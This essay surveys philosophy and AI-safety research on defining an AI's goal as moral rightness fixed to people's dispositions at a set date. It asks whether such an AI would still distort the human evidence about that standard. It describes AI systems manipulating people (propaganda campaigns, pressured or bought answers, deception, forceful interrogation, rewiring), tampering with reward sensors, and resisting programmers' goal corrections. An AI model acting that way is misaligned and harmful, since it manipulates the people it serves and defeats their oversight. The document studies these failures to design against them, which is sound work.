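# Manipulating the Evidence About Rightness When Rightness Itself Is Fixed

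## What fixing rightness does, and what it leaves open

The builders of a highly capable artificial intelligence (AI) have to give it a goal, and one candidate is to do what is morally right. The AI then has to work out which acts are right, and how it does so depends on what "right" means. In one family of moral theories, an act is right if suitable people would approve of it under suitable conditions. On such a theory, an AI able to change what people approve of might also be able to change what is right. Philosophers can block this by defining "right" in terms of what people, as they are at a set date, would approve of. But the AI still has to learn what those people would approve of, and it learns much of this from living people whom it can influence.

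### The moral rightness proposal

The philosopher Nick Bostrom considers the instruction in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, under the name "moral rightness". A superintelligence is a system whose abilities far exceed those of humans. As the mathematician Olle Häggström describes the idea in *Superintelligence odds and ends II* (2014), people have so far failed to figure out what is objectively right, but a superintelligence might succeed and should then adopt the result as its own values. Bostrom had argued in an earlier paper on the ethics of advanced AI that so far as ethics is a matter of thinking well, a superintelligence could be much better at it than people are.

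Telling a superintelligence to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be, is appealing partly for its modesty, since it seems to leave room for correcting moral mistakes. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an entry in an online reference work on AI, uses the ancient Greeks as a cautionary example. If they had written their own ideals into a superintelligence, they would have asked it to promote, among other virtues, a glorious death in battle. People today may be making equally large mistakes.

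Fixing rightness also leaves the machine to interpret what "morally right" means. According to Productivity Readers' (2020) notes on *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggests that a system with a general command of natural language could use it to work out what people mean by the phrase. If the system finds no suitable moral truth, it should shut down or fall back on what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought longer. Häggström, who is inclined to think that no objective morality exists, also wants the designers to specify a harmless default.

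Bostrom himself worries that the proposal could lead to human extinction. If the true morality demands the greatest possible balance of pleasure over suffering, an AI acting on it might convert the accessible universe into whatever matter produces pleasure most efficiently. Human brains are not that matter, so everyone would die. A meaning of "right" based on human approval looks safer in this respect, because the conversion would then be right only if people who understood it would approve. This is one reason to take the response-based reading of the instruction seriously. That reading also has a long history in philosophy, independent of AI.

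### Rightness as a response

Colour is the usual model. To call a tomato red, on one view, is to say that it would look a certain way to normal observers in normal light. Vallentyne (1995), in *Response-Dependence, Rigidification, and Objectivity*, gives the general pattern and its moral version, which he states for wrongness: an act is wrong just in case any being of a certain sort, considering the act under certain conditions, would disapprove of it. Turned round, the same pattern gives response-dependent rightness:

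*x* is right if and only if people of kind *B* would approve of *x* under conditions *C*.

The pattern's meaning depends on how one fills in *B* and *C*. David Lewis's theory of value has the same form. In *Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis 1999, reprinted from 1989), he counts as values exactly those things that we are disposed to value under ideal conditions. He then has to say who "we" are and which conditions are ideal, and he treats both as open questions. *B* needs some restriction if the pattern is to mean anything. Vallentyne points out that without one even squareness fits the pattern, since a thing is square just in case a perfect detector of squares would perceive it as square. He favours admitting only beings that actually exist, or only actual humans. Here *B* is human beings as they actually are at a set date, and the choice of people and date counts as settled.

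The pattern allows a whole society to be wrong, because people often judge in haste or without the facts and so are not in conditions *C*. It also allows gaps. If some of the people in *B* would approve of an act and others would disapprove, the act may be neither permissible nor impermissible. Vallentyne thinks this is tolerable as long as such cases are few.

The direction of explanation matters more for an AI. "Right" and "would be approved of" might go together because people are good at detecting rightness, or because approval makes an act right. Koons (2003), in *Why Response-Dependence Theories of Morality Are False*, traces the distinction to Plato's *Euthyphro* and notes that response-dependence theorists hold the second view. But if approval makes acts right, it seems that anyone who can produce approval can also produce rightness.

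To see how, write *D*(*t*) for people's dispositions at time *t*: what they would approve and disapprove of, whether or not anyone asks them. The simplest account judges each act by the people around when the agent performs it:

An act at time *t* is right if and only if people with dispositions *D*(*t*) would approve of it under conditions *C*.

Vallentyne calls accounts of this kind non-rigid and objects to them by appealing to "depraved reactions". A mutation, or a change in the atmosphere that affects character, might lead people to approve of torture for fun. On the non-rigid account, torture for fun would then be permissible, which strikes him as crazy. We would rather say that these people had become depraved.

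The atmosphere in Vallentyne's example changes by accident, but an AI could cause such a change on purpose. Suppose an AI is considering whether to flood an inhabited valley for a reservoir, and the people concerned would disapprove if they understood the plan. Flooding the valley is therefore wrong, and the AI can look for a better plan. Or it can spend ten years on broadcasts and schooling that make people indifferent to old villages, and then flood the valley. By the tenth year, people would approve, given their new dispositions, even if they were fully informed and had time to think. The flooding has become right, and the AI has followed its instruction. If changing people is easier than finding a better plan, an AI that pursues rightness defined this way has a reason to change them.

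Disapproval could partly limit this, since the ten-year campaign is itself an act and the people around at its start may disapprove of it. But an AI could move in small steps, each acceptable to the people the previous step produced, or accept one wrong act at the start for the sake of many right ones later.

Arbital has a version of the problem in which a single person considers taking a pill that makes secret murder seem right to whoever takes it. This person should not reason that the murders will be fine once the pill has worked, and that "this is a great pill to take". The AI in the valley is in effect giving the pill to everyone else.

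Vallentyne grants that the problem shrinks if conditions *C* require people to be fully informed, rational and benevolent. But as long as what they would approve of depends partly on the dispositions people happen to have at the time, it varies when those dispositions vary. Making the judges perfectly rational and benevolent removes this dependence but raises another problem, which he credits to Geoffrey Sayre-McCord. Such judges are so unlike the rest of us that it is unclear why their responses should guide anyone's practical judgements.

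### Tying the word to actual people

Lewis gave an example of the general worry. Human psychology could have been different, and we might have been disposed, even under ideal conditions, to value "seasickness and petty sleaze above all else". It seems wrong to say that those things would then have been values.

The usual reply is rigidification, which ties the meaning of "right" or "good" to the responses people actually have, not those they might have had. Koons quotes two versions. In 1987, David Wiggins held that a thing is good if and only if it calls forth or makes appropriate a sentiment of approbation, given the propensities to respond "that we actually have". Two years later, Lewis wrote that the things that count as values are "those that we are actually disposed to value". When we imagine the world of the seasickness lovers, we therefore judge it by our own dispositions, so seasickness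 is worthless there even though people value it.

For the purpose of instructing an AI, the word "actually" does not do quite enough. It screens off merely possible people, but an AI operates in the actual world, and the people it has altered are as actual as anyone. The account needs a date as well. Vallentyne describes one that has it, on which the truth of a moral claim depends on how the members of the speaker's society would respond at the time, and in the world, in which the speaker makes the claim. Using *D*(0) and *C*(0) for the dispositions and conditions at the set date, the standard becomes:

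An act at any time is right if and only if people with dispositions *D*(0) would approve of it under conditions *C*(0).

On Vallentyne's version, each new use of "wrong" refers to the speaker's society at that moment, much as each use of "now" refers to a new time. An AI that restated its instruction to itself every year would therefore follow a new standard every year. Vallentyne leaves this problem to a footnote, where he mentions but does not develop the remedy of privileging one occasion of use. The remedy is modeled on Saul Kripke's account of names, in which an initial baptism fixes what a name refers to and later speakers inherit the reference. The instruction would then keep the meaning it had on the day someone gave it.

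Once rigidification has fixed the standard of rightness at a date, no later act of the AI can change what is right, because *D*(0) is a fact about the past and causes do not work backwards. The ten years of broadcasts therefore leave the standard unchanged, and flooding the valley is as wrong in the tenth year as it was in the first, whatever the inhabitants have come to think.

Lewis himself wrote that the "trick of rigidifying" seemed to "hinder the expression of our worry" more than to remove it. His theory does not quite imply that different things would have been values had we been differently disposed, but he thought "it comes too close for comfort". Michael Smith explains why such replies are unsatisfying in his part of *Dispositional Theories of Value*, the 1989 symposium by Smith, Lewis and Johnston where Lewis's paper first appeared. Suppose Smith cares about justice and someone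 asks why that is any less arbitrary than disliking people who grin constantly. He could answer that he actually dislikes even the version of himself, in another possible world, who cares only for himself. But that other self dislikes him too. Each can judge all worlds by his own attitudes, and rigidifying gives neither any standing over the other. Smith had offered such a reply in an earlier paper, and he says here that he is correcting it.

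This seems right, and rigidification does not show that the dispositions people have at the set date deserve their authority. If someone had fixed the date in the world of the seasickness lovers, rigidification would have protected seasickness. But it does settle a separate question, which is whether an agent bound by a standard can rewrite it. An AI that must take *D*(0) as its standard cannot loosen the constraint by producing people who would have chosen a different standard.

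### What the responses pick out

Vallentyne goes further and argues that once someone has fixed the responses, rightness is no longer a matter of responses. He argues from the case of wrongness and disapproval, observing that people must disapprove of something about the act. If their disapproval came at random, or depended only on the surroundings, no feature of the act would make the act wrong. So some features must be enough, given the laws of nature and the specified conditions, to cause the disapproval. These may include causing pain for fun, deceiving people and breaking agreements.

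He then combines these features into a single attribute, *N*, which an act has if and only if it has at least one of them. Under the fixed conditions, people with the fixed dispositions disapprove of an act exactly when it has *N*.

The next step requires rigidity. On a non-rigid account, the features that draw disapproval may be *N* in one society and something else in another, and wrongness shifts accordingly. On a rigid account, the dispositions, the conditions and the laws connecting them are the same for every act one might assess. An act in any possible world, at any time, is therefore wrong if and only if it has *N*. Vallentyne holds that attributes that necessarily go together in this way are the same attribute, so wrongness is *N*, and disapproval serves only to identify which attribute we are talking about.

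Vallentyne compares this to water. Suppose "water" means whatever has the chemical structure that the clear liquid we drink and find in our rivers actually has. We use rivers and drinking to identify H2O, but they don't determine what counts as water. In another world, or in the future, a different liquid could fill the rivers and people could drink it, and it would not be water. In the same way, people could come to respond quite differently to acts that have *N*, and those acts would still be wrong. Vallentyne concludes that rigid accounts are a form of objectivism that happens to use human responses to pick out an objective attribute.

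Vallentyne acknowledges that identifying wrongness with *N* depends on a generous notion of an attribute. Some philosophers deny that "deceives someone or breaks an agreement" names a real attribute, as opposed to a list of two. Others think attributes have internal structure, so that two of them can occur together in every possible case and still differ. Anyone who holds either view can reject the identification. The practical conclusion for an AI still holds, because it needs only the weaker claim that which acts are wrong does not vary with anyone's later responses, and that claim follows from fixing the dispositions and conditions at the outset.

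Even when the standard of rightness is fixed, an AI could change which particular acts are right by changing the facts to which the standard applies. Koons observes that good-natured teasing may be acceptable when its target is thick-skinned and cruel when the target is sensitive. The same rule against cruelty applies in both cases, so an AI that toughened people up could change which remarks are permissible without changing the rule. Similarly, if people at the set date would approve of giving others the food they enjoy, then an AI that changes someone's tastes changes which meal it is right to serve them. Whether it is right to toughen people up or change their tastes also depends on what people with dispositions *D*(0) would approve of.

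### From standard to evidence

Even if later responses do not make acts right, they can still be evidence of which acts are right. Koons calls a response right-making if it makes the act right, and right-indicating if it is only a sign that the act is right. He uses this distinction against response-dependence in general, since he thinks emotions and desires can indicate that an act is right but never make it so. A defender of rigidification can agree with him that any response after the set date, such as approval next year, is at best right-indicating.

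People's current dispositions, *D*(*t*), may still be very good evidence about their dispositions at the set date, *D*(0). In *Emotional Reactions and Ascriptions of Value*, Svavarsdóttir (2020) describes how people ordinarily find out whether something has value. They get clear on what it is like and see whether they respond to it as someone who values it for its own sake would. In doing this, they learn about their own dispositions, and an AI that watches or asks them learns about those dispositions indirectly. So long as people have not changed much since the set date, what the AI learns about *D*(*t*) is also information about *D*(0).

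The AI could try to rely only on evidence from before the set date. Diaries, votes, laws and arguments from that period bear on *D*(0), and later persuasion does not alter what they record. But they contain little about questions nobody had yet thought of, which are the questions a superintelligence is likely to raise. Arbital's answer is that a sufficiently intelligent AI could build a good model of a person's actual mind and estimate what that mind would conclude with more knowledge and more time to consider arguments. But much of the data for such a model would come from living people after the set date, when the AI is already acting in the world.

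Fixing rightness is like defining the metre as the length of a certain metal bar at noon on a certain day. If somebody bends the bar the next year, every measurement taken with it will be off, and a carpenter who relies on it will cut tables to the wrong size. But the metre will not have changed, and neither will the length in metres of any existing table. The non-rigid account of rightness is like defining the metre as the bar's length at the time of measurement. Under that definition, bending the bar would change how many metres long the tables are.

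Under the undated definition the bar can never be wrong, since the metre is whatever length the bar has. A drawback of the dated definition is that the bar can give everyone who uses it wrong measurements, and if there is no other bar to check it against, the community may never find out. The table would still have a definite length in metres, but no one would be in a position to know it. Rigidification likewise makes error about rightness possible, where on a crude non-rigid account manipulation would have made the new opinion true.

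### Three places to interfere

Someone can produce a false reading from the bar without changing the past. They can bend the bar, heat the room so that an undamaged bar expands, or write the wrong number in the book. An AI that gets its evidence about rightness from people can falsify that evidence in corresponding ways, by altering people's dispositions, the conditions in which they judge, or what they report.

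In the valley, the ten years of broadcasts change the inhabitants' dispositions. By the end, the inhabitants sincerely approve, and more facts or more time would not change their minds. The AI could get its "yes" sooner by changing the conditions under which they judge. It could tell them about the cheap electricity and leave out the villages, or ask them late at night and give them a minute to answer. Their concerns would be unchanged, but their approval is not supposed to count under these conditions. Or the AI could change only what people report, by paying for favourable answers or frightening people out of unfavourable ones. Those who say yes may still disapprove as strongly as before.

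Of these, the broadcasts pose the clearest threat to the standard on a non-rigid account, because changing people's dispositions changes what is right. Rigidification prevents this by fixing the dispositions. Withholding facts changes what is right only if the account fails to specify good conditions. Paying for a "yes" doesn't make an act right on any version of the theory, because the theory concerns what people would approve of, not what they say. All of these methods can still corrupt the evidence about what is right, even when rightness is fixed.

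These manipulations also differ in how hard the damage is to undo. If the AI stops paying for answers, people can go back to saying what they think. If it has kept them in the dark, someone can give them the missing facts and a week to consider. The broadcasts have no comparable remedy. The inhabitants are informed, rested and honest when they say yes, and almost the only evidence that their answer departs from the fixed standard is whatever record survives of what people were like at the date the standard refers to.

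The borders are not always sharp. A film about the valley may teach its viewers something, change what they care about, or do both. Arbital would exclude arguments that work by "hacking my brain", and its imagined example is a pattern of rotating pixels that changes a person's mind without giving any reason. But most influence is more ordinary than that, and Koons maintains that no disposition is free of upbringing and earlier moral commitments.

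An AI with the fixed standard as its goal cannot make flooding the valley right. But it can make nearly everyone say and believe that the flooding is right, and it has to decide what to do partly from what people say and believe. One might expect it to protect this evidence, as a surveyor who wants true lengths would keep a measuring bar straight. It remains to be asked whether the AI's power over the evidence matters if it cannot change the standard.

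## The case that a fixed target gives no reason to distort the evidence

Some researchers conclude that if the standard of rightness is fixed, an AI has no reason to distort the evidence about it. On this view, an AI that wants to do what is right gains nothing by getting people to say that something else is right, and it may lose the information it needs.

### A goal the AI can be wrong about

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a book-length design for a benevolent AI, starts from an AI that regards its goals as correct by definition. Suppose it has three goals and its programmers want to delete one. If it lets them, its future self will work for only two of its present goals instead of all three. Stopping them is better by its present goals, so it resists correction.

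Making the AI defer to the programmer's wishes can go wrong in another way. In one of Yudkowsky's imagined dialogues, an AI concludes that its real goal must be the programmer's satisfaction with its goals, and it offers to rewire his brain for maximum satisfaction. When he protests, the AI agrees that he is dissatisfied with this line of thought but says he will soon be completely satisfied with it. The valley example has the same problem, with ten years of broadcasts instead of brain surgery.

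Yudkowsky's remedy is "external reference semantics", in which the AI treats its account of its goal, "Friendliness", as a hypothesis about something outside itself. An AI that pursues whatever its concept of Friendliness contains could succeed by replacing the contents with something easier. An AI that pursues one particular description of Friendliness would gain nothing from that, but it would resist any attempt to improve the description. An AI that pursues what the description is meant to capture cannot make its goal easier by editing the concept, just as changing its concept of the sky from blue to green would not change the sky. Corrections from the programmers would give this AI useful information about its goal.

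The programmers' statements now count as evidence, and Yudkowsky calculates how strong that evidence is. In his example, the AI begins 90% sure that some act X is Friendly. Out of 100,000 equally likely possible worlds, X is Friendly and the programmers say so in 72,000. In another 100, X is unfriendly and they mistakenly call it Friendly. On hearing "X is Friendly", the AI therefore becomes 99.86% sure, which is 72,000 out of 72,100. If it hears "X is unfriendly" instead, it becomes 99.9% sure that X is unfriendly. If the programmers say nothing, its confidence that X is Friendly rises to about 95%, because they are more likely to speak up about unfriendly acts than about Friendly ones.

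These figures depend on how the statement came about. Suppose the AI forces the programmers to type "X is Friendly". They would then type it in all 100,000 worlds, but X would be Friendly in only 90,000, so the AI would still be 90% sure. It would have thrown away evidence that could have made it nearly certain whether X is Friendly.

Yudkowsky also explains why such an AI would prefer to keep its sources even when it has no idea what they might tell it. If its description of Friendliness has a 90% chance of being correct, the remaining doubt usually doesn't affect its choices, because the doubt applies equally to every option. It does matter when an option would cut off further information, because an AI that knows more about the last 10% is more likely to achieve it.

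He warns that attaching probabilities to goals does not produce this behaviour by itself. Unless the designers are very careful, the goals will turn into stand-ins for whatever events can adjust the probabilities. He writes that "calling this quantitative strength a 'probability' doesn't make it one", since a number that goes up whenever a programmer presses a key may be only a weight on a goal.

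### Two calculators

Yudkowsky returned to the problem in a 2008 essay, *Morality as Fixed Computation*. He imagines an AI told to "Do what I want". Its score depends on how much of a thing exists and how strongly the programmer wants it. Twenty units of something he weakly desires earn 20 points, and thirty units of something he strongly desires earn 60. If what he wants is hard to get, the AI scores higher by making him crave something plentiful, such as iron atoms, and supplying that.

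Patching the instruction does not help much. If the AI ignores the strength of desires, it still has a reason to make the programmer want something it can be sure of getting. If the designers forbid it to modify him, it cannot talk to him, because talking to people modifies them.

Yudkowsky thinks the problem lies in the question the AI is answering, and he illustrates this with two calculators. When someone presses "2", "+" and "3", an ordinary calculator works out what 2 plus 3 is. A peculiar one works out what it will itself output in response to those keys. Any number the peculiar calculator shows is correct, because showing the number makes it the right answer.

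An AI that asks what people will approve of after it has influenced them is like the peculiar calculator. An AI that asks what people with the dispositions *D*(0) would approve of is like the ordinary one. This second AI can get the answer wrong, and forcing a particular answer would not help it find the right one, just as forcing a calculator to display 7 does not help it add.

Unlike arithmetic, though, morality is hard to write down. Yudkowsky therefore imagines a calculator that wants to build an AI to answer its question but cannot print the question, so the AI has to find it by examining the calculator's transistors. People are in a similar position, since nobody can write out everything they would approve of on reflection. An AI that rearranged the transistors while reading them would answer a different question. The essay does not explain how to build an AI that reads them properly.

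### Learning a reward that only people know

Later researchers gave the idea a mathematical form, direct learning, in which an agent pursues an unknown but fixed reward function and treats what people say and do as evidence about it. A reward function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, which the agent tries to make large. The best-known example, *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), describes a game between a human and a robot. At the start, a quantity θ, which represents what the human cares about, is chosen at random, and only the human sees it. After every move both players receive the same reward, which depends on θ. The robot's reward therefore depends on what the outcome is worth to the human, regardless of what she says about it or what the robot comes to believe.

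θ never changes during the game, so it plays the part that *D*(0) plays in the dated account of rightness.

In the main example, the players make office supplies. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple is worth 1 − θ, with θ somewhere between 0 and 1. The human first makes two items while the robot watches. Then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If every value of θ is equally likely and the robot has learned nothing, 90 of one kind would earn 45 on average, so it makes 50 of each and earns 50. If the human has just made two paperclips because she prefers them, θ must be above one half and averages 0.75. The robot then makes 90 paperclips and earns 67.5 on average. The same reasoning applies if she makes two staples.

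If the robot jammed her staple machine, she would make paperclips whatever she preferred. The robot would learn nothing from her two paperclips, and its expected reward would fall back to 50. It therefore does better to leave the machine alone, even without a rule against jamming it. The human also has a reason to make her preferences clear. If she is nearly indifferent, she might make one of each item to show it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that acting as if no robot were watching is generally not the best way to teach one.

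### Tracing what an agent can gain

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) generalizes the argument with a causal influence diagram, which is a drawing of a decision problem. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the rewards it tries to increase, and circles for everything else. A solid arrow from one shape to another means that the first can affect the second. A dotted arrow into a square shows what the agent knows when it makes that decision.

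In the drawing for the valley, the first square is the AI's choice between asking the inhabitants about the flooding straight away and broadcasting to them first. A solid arrow leads from this square to a circle for their answer, and a dotted arrow leads from the answer to a second square, where the AI decides whether to flood the valley. That decision affects the state of the valley, which affects the reward. Another circle, with no arrows leading into it, stands for the fixed standard. One arrow leads from the standard to the answer, because people's answers reflect it, and another leads to the reward, because the standard determines what each outcome is worth.

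An agent can gain by influencing something only if a path of arrows runs from that thing to the agent's reward, a rule that also appears in *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020). No path runs from the AI's decisions to the standard, so the AI cannot influence the standard. The path from the inhabitants' answer to the reward goes through the AI's later decision about the flooding, so the answer can help the AI only by giving it information that helps it decide.

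This is the reasoning behind what Everitt and colleagues call Claim 4. A direct learner's only possible reason to influence what people tell it is to make the data more informative about the reward function they intend. The claim needs three assumptions, each of which amounts to leaving an arrow out of the drawing:

- **The data are private to the agent.** What people tell it has no effect of its own on the world.
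- **The intended reward function does not itself affect what happens in the world.** The data therefore carry no news about future events, only about what is worth doing.
- **Rewards do not depend on the data.** An outcome is not worth more because someone said it was.

Direct learning secures the last of these by design. The other two are harder to secure. Inhabitants who really disapprove of the dam may sabotage it, so their answers also help the AI predict trouble, and it might want to know their views to get round them. Privacy is the most doubtful. Suppose a "yes" from the inhabitants releases the money for the dam. An AI already fairly sure that flooding is right would then want the "yes" for the money, whether or not it learned anything, and might press people to give it. Approval very often works like this, since people ask for it to decide what to allow. Everitt and colleagues concede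 that many situations may not fully satisfy the matching assumptions for another design.

When the assumptions hold, the result is strong because it does not depend on the AI being too weak or ignorant to manipulate anyone. A smarter AI would be better at manipulating people but would still gain nothing by biasing their answers. However, the diagram can only rule out reasons to interfere. An arrow means that one thing may affect another, so a path shows only that an agent might have such a reason.

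### Asking honestly or pressing for an answer

In a small example, an AI must do act A or act B, and each is equally likely to be the right one. Doing A is worth 10 if A is right, doing B is worth 1 if B is right, and doing the wrong act is worth nothing. The values 10 and 1 come from *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020), which assigns them to two careers that a child is choosing between. Before acting, the AI can either ask people honestly, and they will always tell it the truth, or press them, and they will always say "A".

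A direct learner that asks honestly will find out which act is right and do it. Half the time it gets 10 and half the time it gets 1, so it expects 5.5. If it presses, it hears "A" but knows it would have heard "A" whichever act was right. It still considers the two acts equally likely to be right, so it does A, which is worth 10 half the time and nothing otherwise. It expects 5, the same as if it had not asked and less than 5.5, so it asks honestly.

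Now take a say-so agent, which counts whatever people say is right as right. If it asks honestly, it also expects 5.5. It presses people instead, because they then say "A", which makes A count as right, and doing A earns 10 for certain.

| | Asks honestly | Presses for "A" |
|---|---|---|
| Direct learner expects | 5.5 | 5 |
| Say-so agent expects | 5.5 | 10 |

The two agents know the same facts about people, and both know that pressing always produces an "A". Only the say-so agent is rewarded for the "A" itself. Its 10 is worth 5 on average by the fixed standard.

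Milder pressure lowers the direct learner's expected value by less than full pressure does, but never raises it. Suppose pressure makes people say "A" in only half the cases where B is right. An answer of "B" is then always right, and an answer of "A" is right two times in three. The direct learner follows the answers and has an expected value of 5.25, halfway between the values with honest answers and with full pressure.

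The direct learner still has reason to ask, even though the answer could be bad news. If it hears "B", its expected reward drops from 5 to 1. But if B is right and it has not asked, it will do A and get nothing, whereas asking lets it collect the 1. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, cite the general result as a classic theorem: for someone deciding alone, more informative observations never lead to worse solutions.

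The direct learner's preference for honesty can be weak, however. If *p* is the probability that A is right, and *a* and *b* are what the two acts are worth when right, honest asking beats full pressing by the smaller of *pa* and (1 − *p*)*b*, which here is 0.5. Making A worth 1,000 would leave that margin at 0.5. If asking reduced the payoff by more than that, the AI would do A without consulting anyone, since it would have no reason to press people or to listen to them.

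### Why an agent cannot plan to be persuaded

Behind the example is a rule of probability that Yudkowsky calls conservation of expected evidence, in an essay of that name. The average of what one expects to believe after an observation, weighted by how likely each result is, must equal what one believes now. For a hypothesis *H* and a piece of evidence *E*:

*P*(*H*) = *P*(*E*) × *P*(*H* | *E*) + *P*(not *E*) × *P*(*H* | not *E*)

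Here *P*(*H* | *E*) is the probability of *H* after seeing *E*. The two products on the right are the probabilities that *H* is true with *E* and without it, so they add up to the probability of *H*.

The essay's example of breaking the rule is the witch trials that the confessor Spee described. If an accused woman fled, her accusers took it as proof of guilt, and if she stayed, they said the devil had kept her from fleeing. Accusers who were going to become surer of her guilt whatever she did should have been surer already, or admitted that her behaviour was not evidence.

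The rule covers estimates as well as yes-or-no questions. In a case from *The Principle of Redundant Reflection* (2025), an analyst's best guess at a success rate is one half, and she plans two trials. There is a 3 in 10 chance of zero successes, which would lower her guess to one third, a 4 in 10 chance of one success, which would leave it at one half, and a 3 in 10 chance of two successes, which would raise it to two thirds. The average of these possible guesses, weighted by their chances, is one half, the same as her current guess.

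The direct learner, which starts out 50% confident that A is right, obeys the rule. Asking honestly is equally likely to move it to 100% or 0%, so its expected confidence stays at 50%, and pressing leaves it at 50% too. The say-so agent also starts at 50%, but it expects that pressing will make it certain A is right, so it can plan to change its own belief. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, explain the difference with a fridge. Deciding to look inside should not change my belief about whether there is milk, though seeing milk there should. The manipulator is like someone who opens the fridge while holding a picture of milk in front of his eyes.

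Stuart Armstrong, who has written extensively on how AI systems might learn values, doubts that the rule will hold for values unless designers build it in. In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015), he argues that an agent which follows its current values while learning its future ones has a motive to manipulate the learning. In a discussion under his post *value learning ultrasophisticated cake or death*, he describes a child who thinks taking a cookie becomes wrong only when his mother says so. The child knows what she would say, so he takes the cookie without asking. One commenter replies that an AI which confidently predicts a scolding for an action already has evidence that it should not take that action.

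Both seem right because they describe different agents. Armstrong grants that standard Bayesian agents, which update their beliefs by the rules of probability, do not reject bad news. He is worried about agents that do not treat their values as beliefs about anything. He proposes that an AI's expected future confidence that a given set of values is correct must be the same whichever action it takes. The child breaks this condition because asking would predictably change his mind and not asking would not. A direct learner satisfies it automatically if its beliefs are consistent with one another.

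Everitt and Hutter show how easily an agent's predictions about evidence can conflict with how it interprets that evidence. One of their agents uses its reward signal as evidence about an unknown true utility function, which sounds like direct learning. It correctly predicts that a sensor it has tampered with will report the maximum, but then interprets the report as if the sensor were sound. They prove that this agent values its options exactly as an agent that maximises the signal does. In the example above, it would predict that people who are pressed will say "A", and then believe them when they do. Everitt and Hutter fix this by allowing only actions for which the agent's predictions about the signal agree with the assumptions it uses to interpret that signal. Even then, a consistent agent can misjudge how people's answers relate to what is right if its likelihood model is wrong.

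### Harm in the search for information

Under Claim 4, the direct learner's only reason to influence people is to get better information from them. Everitt and colleagues say this is often desirable but admit it can be a problem, "for example, if the agent forcefully interrogates the user". Armstrong had raised the same concern in *Proper value learning through indifference*, where he wrote that nobody knows what an AI with a strong desire to improve its values would see as the most efficient way to do it.

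The A-or-B example shows how the temptation can arise. Suppose that people who are asked politely answer correctly only 90% of the time, whichever act is right. If they say "B", there is a 10% chance that A is right, and a 10% chance of 10 is worth more than a 90% chance of 1. The AI therefore does A whatever they say, so it gains nothing by asking politely, and its expected value is 5. A harsh interrogation that always extracted the truth would raise this to 5.5, so the AI does better by interrogating them if it puts the harm at less than 0.5.

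A defender of direct learning can answer that the harm does count, because if people at the set date would disapprove of interrogation, it is wrong by the fixed standard and the AI loses reward by doing it. This answer is good but incomplete. The AI has to estimate how wrong interrogation is from the same incomplete knowledge it is trying to improve, and it may badly underestimate the harm when it has the most to learn.

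An assistant can also have reason to deceive someone in order to learn what she wants. Emmons and colleagues describe an assistant that shares a woman's goals but doesn't know whether she prefers computers built around ordinary processors or around graphics chips. She is choosing between two machines, both with ordinary processors. The assistant makes one appear to have graphics chips so that her choice will reveal her preference, which will help it with later jobs. If she simply picks the machine she likes best, misleading her is its best policy. The incentive disappears if she can tell the assistant her preferences directly and without effort. This is a reason to give people easy ways to volunteer information, though Emmons and colleagues note that asking every time would be cumbersome when there are many decisions.

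An informative answer also doesn't have to be honest. *Conservation of Expected Ethics isn't enough*, another of Armstrong's posts, lists things an AI could do without biasing its expected conclusions. It could ask people casually or emphatically, build a robot that randomly rewires them to answer one way or the other, or build one that predicts their answers and rewires them to say the opposite. Random rewiring destroys information, so a direct learner has no use for it. Reversed answers are as informative as honest ones to an AI that knows they are reversed. It would expect 5.5 from either, and its only reason to prefer honest answers would be that rewiring people is wrong, if it has learned that.

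A direct learner's need for evidence also ends once it is certain which acts are right. People's answers can then teach it nothing more, so it no longer has an evidential reason to leave their opinions as it found them.

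## The case that the learning process itself must be beyond the system's influence

A direct learner doesn't try to influence people's answers because it treats them as evidence about something it cannot change. But designers who intend to build such an agent can end up with a different one, since a rule for updating on what people say can look like a rule for weighing evidence without being one. Some researchers therefore want a guarantee that nothing the AI does can steer the conclusions its updating rule produces. Armstrong and colleagues worked out what this guarantee requires and what can go wrong without it.

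### Cake or death

The problem goes back to Armstrong's post *Cake, or death!*, in which an AI thinks that baking people cakes and killing them are equally likely to be the right thing to do. It can produce one cake or three deaths, and each cake or death is worth 1 if it is the right kind of outcome and 0 otherwise. Before acting, the AI can ask its programmer which is right, and it will adopt the answer.

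Suppose the system thinks the programmer is equally likely to say cake or death. If it asks, it will end up with one cake worth 1 or three deaths worth 3, an average of 2. If it doesn't ask, it stays undecided and causes three deaths, which it values at half of 3, or 1.5. Asking has the higher expected value, so the system asks.

Once the AI works out that the programmer would say "cake", asking is worth only 1. Not asking is still worth 1.5, because the AI changes its mind when it hears the answer, not when it predicts it. So it doesn't ask, and causes three deaths. If cake were easier to produce than death, the same AI would be eager to ask, and Armstrong notes in his 2015 paper that it would sacrifice some utility to get the answer.

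Even when the AI can't predict the answer, it can avoid asking if it makes the cruder mistake of judging its later actions by the values it has before asking. One cake is then worth 0.5 and three deaths are worth 1.5, so asking is worth 1 on average, and the AI prefers the 1.5 it gets by not asking.

One reader of the post objected, like the commenter in the cookie example, that an answer the AI can predict is already evidence. Armstrong replied that his possible worlds include only what actually happens, so if the AI never asks, its world contains no answer. The reader then suggested that a possible world should specify what would happen under each course of action the AI might take. The programmer's answer would then be a fact about the world whether or not anyone asked, and the problem would seem to go away. The later theory uses worlds of this kind.

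### What a learning process is

Armstrong and colleagues consider an agent that acts for a fixed number of steps and makes an observation after each action. Their definitions use six symbols:

- *h* is a complete history, the full sequence of actions and observations.
- *π* is a policy, the rule by which the agent chooses each action in light of what has happened so far.
- *μ* is an environment, which gives the probability of each observation after each action. The agent's prior, *ξ*, is how likely it initially thinks each environment is.
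- *R* is a reward function, which gives every complete history a number.
- *ρ* is the learning process. It gives *P*(*R* | *h*, *ρ*), the probability that *R* is the correct reward function after history *h*.

This definition of a learning process is deliberately broad. It even covers an AI that writes down its own reward function and then reads it. The value of a policy is:

*V*(*π*) = sum over *h* of *P*(*h* | *π*, *ξ*) × [sum over *R* of *P*(*R* | *h*, *ρ*) × *R*(*h*)]

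The agent scores each history the policy might lead to as a whole, using the reward functions it would believe in at the end of that history. An action can therefore raise the value either by leading to a history that a given reward function scores more highly or by leading the agent to believe in a reward function that gives higher scores.

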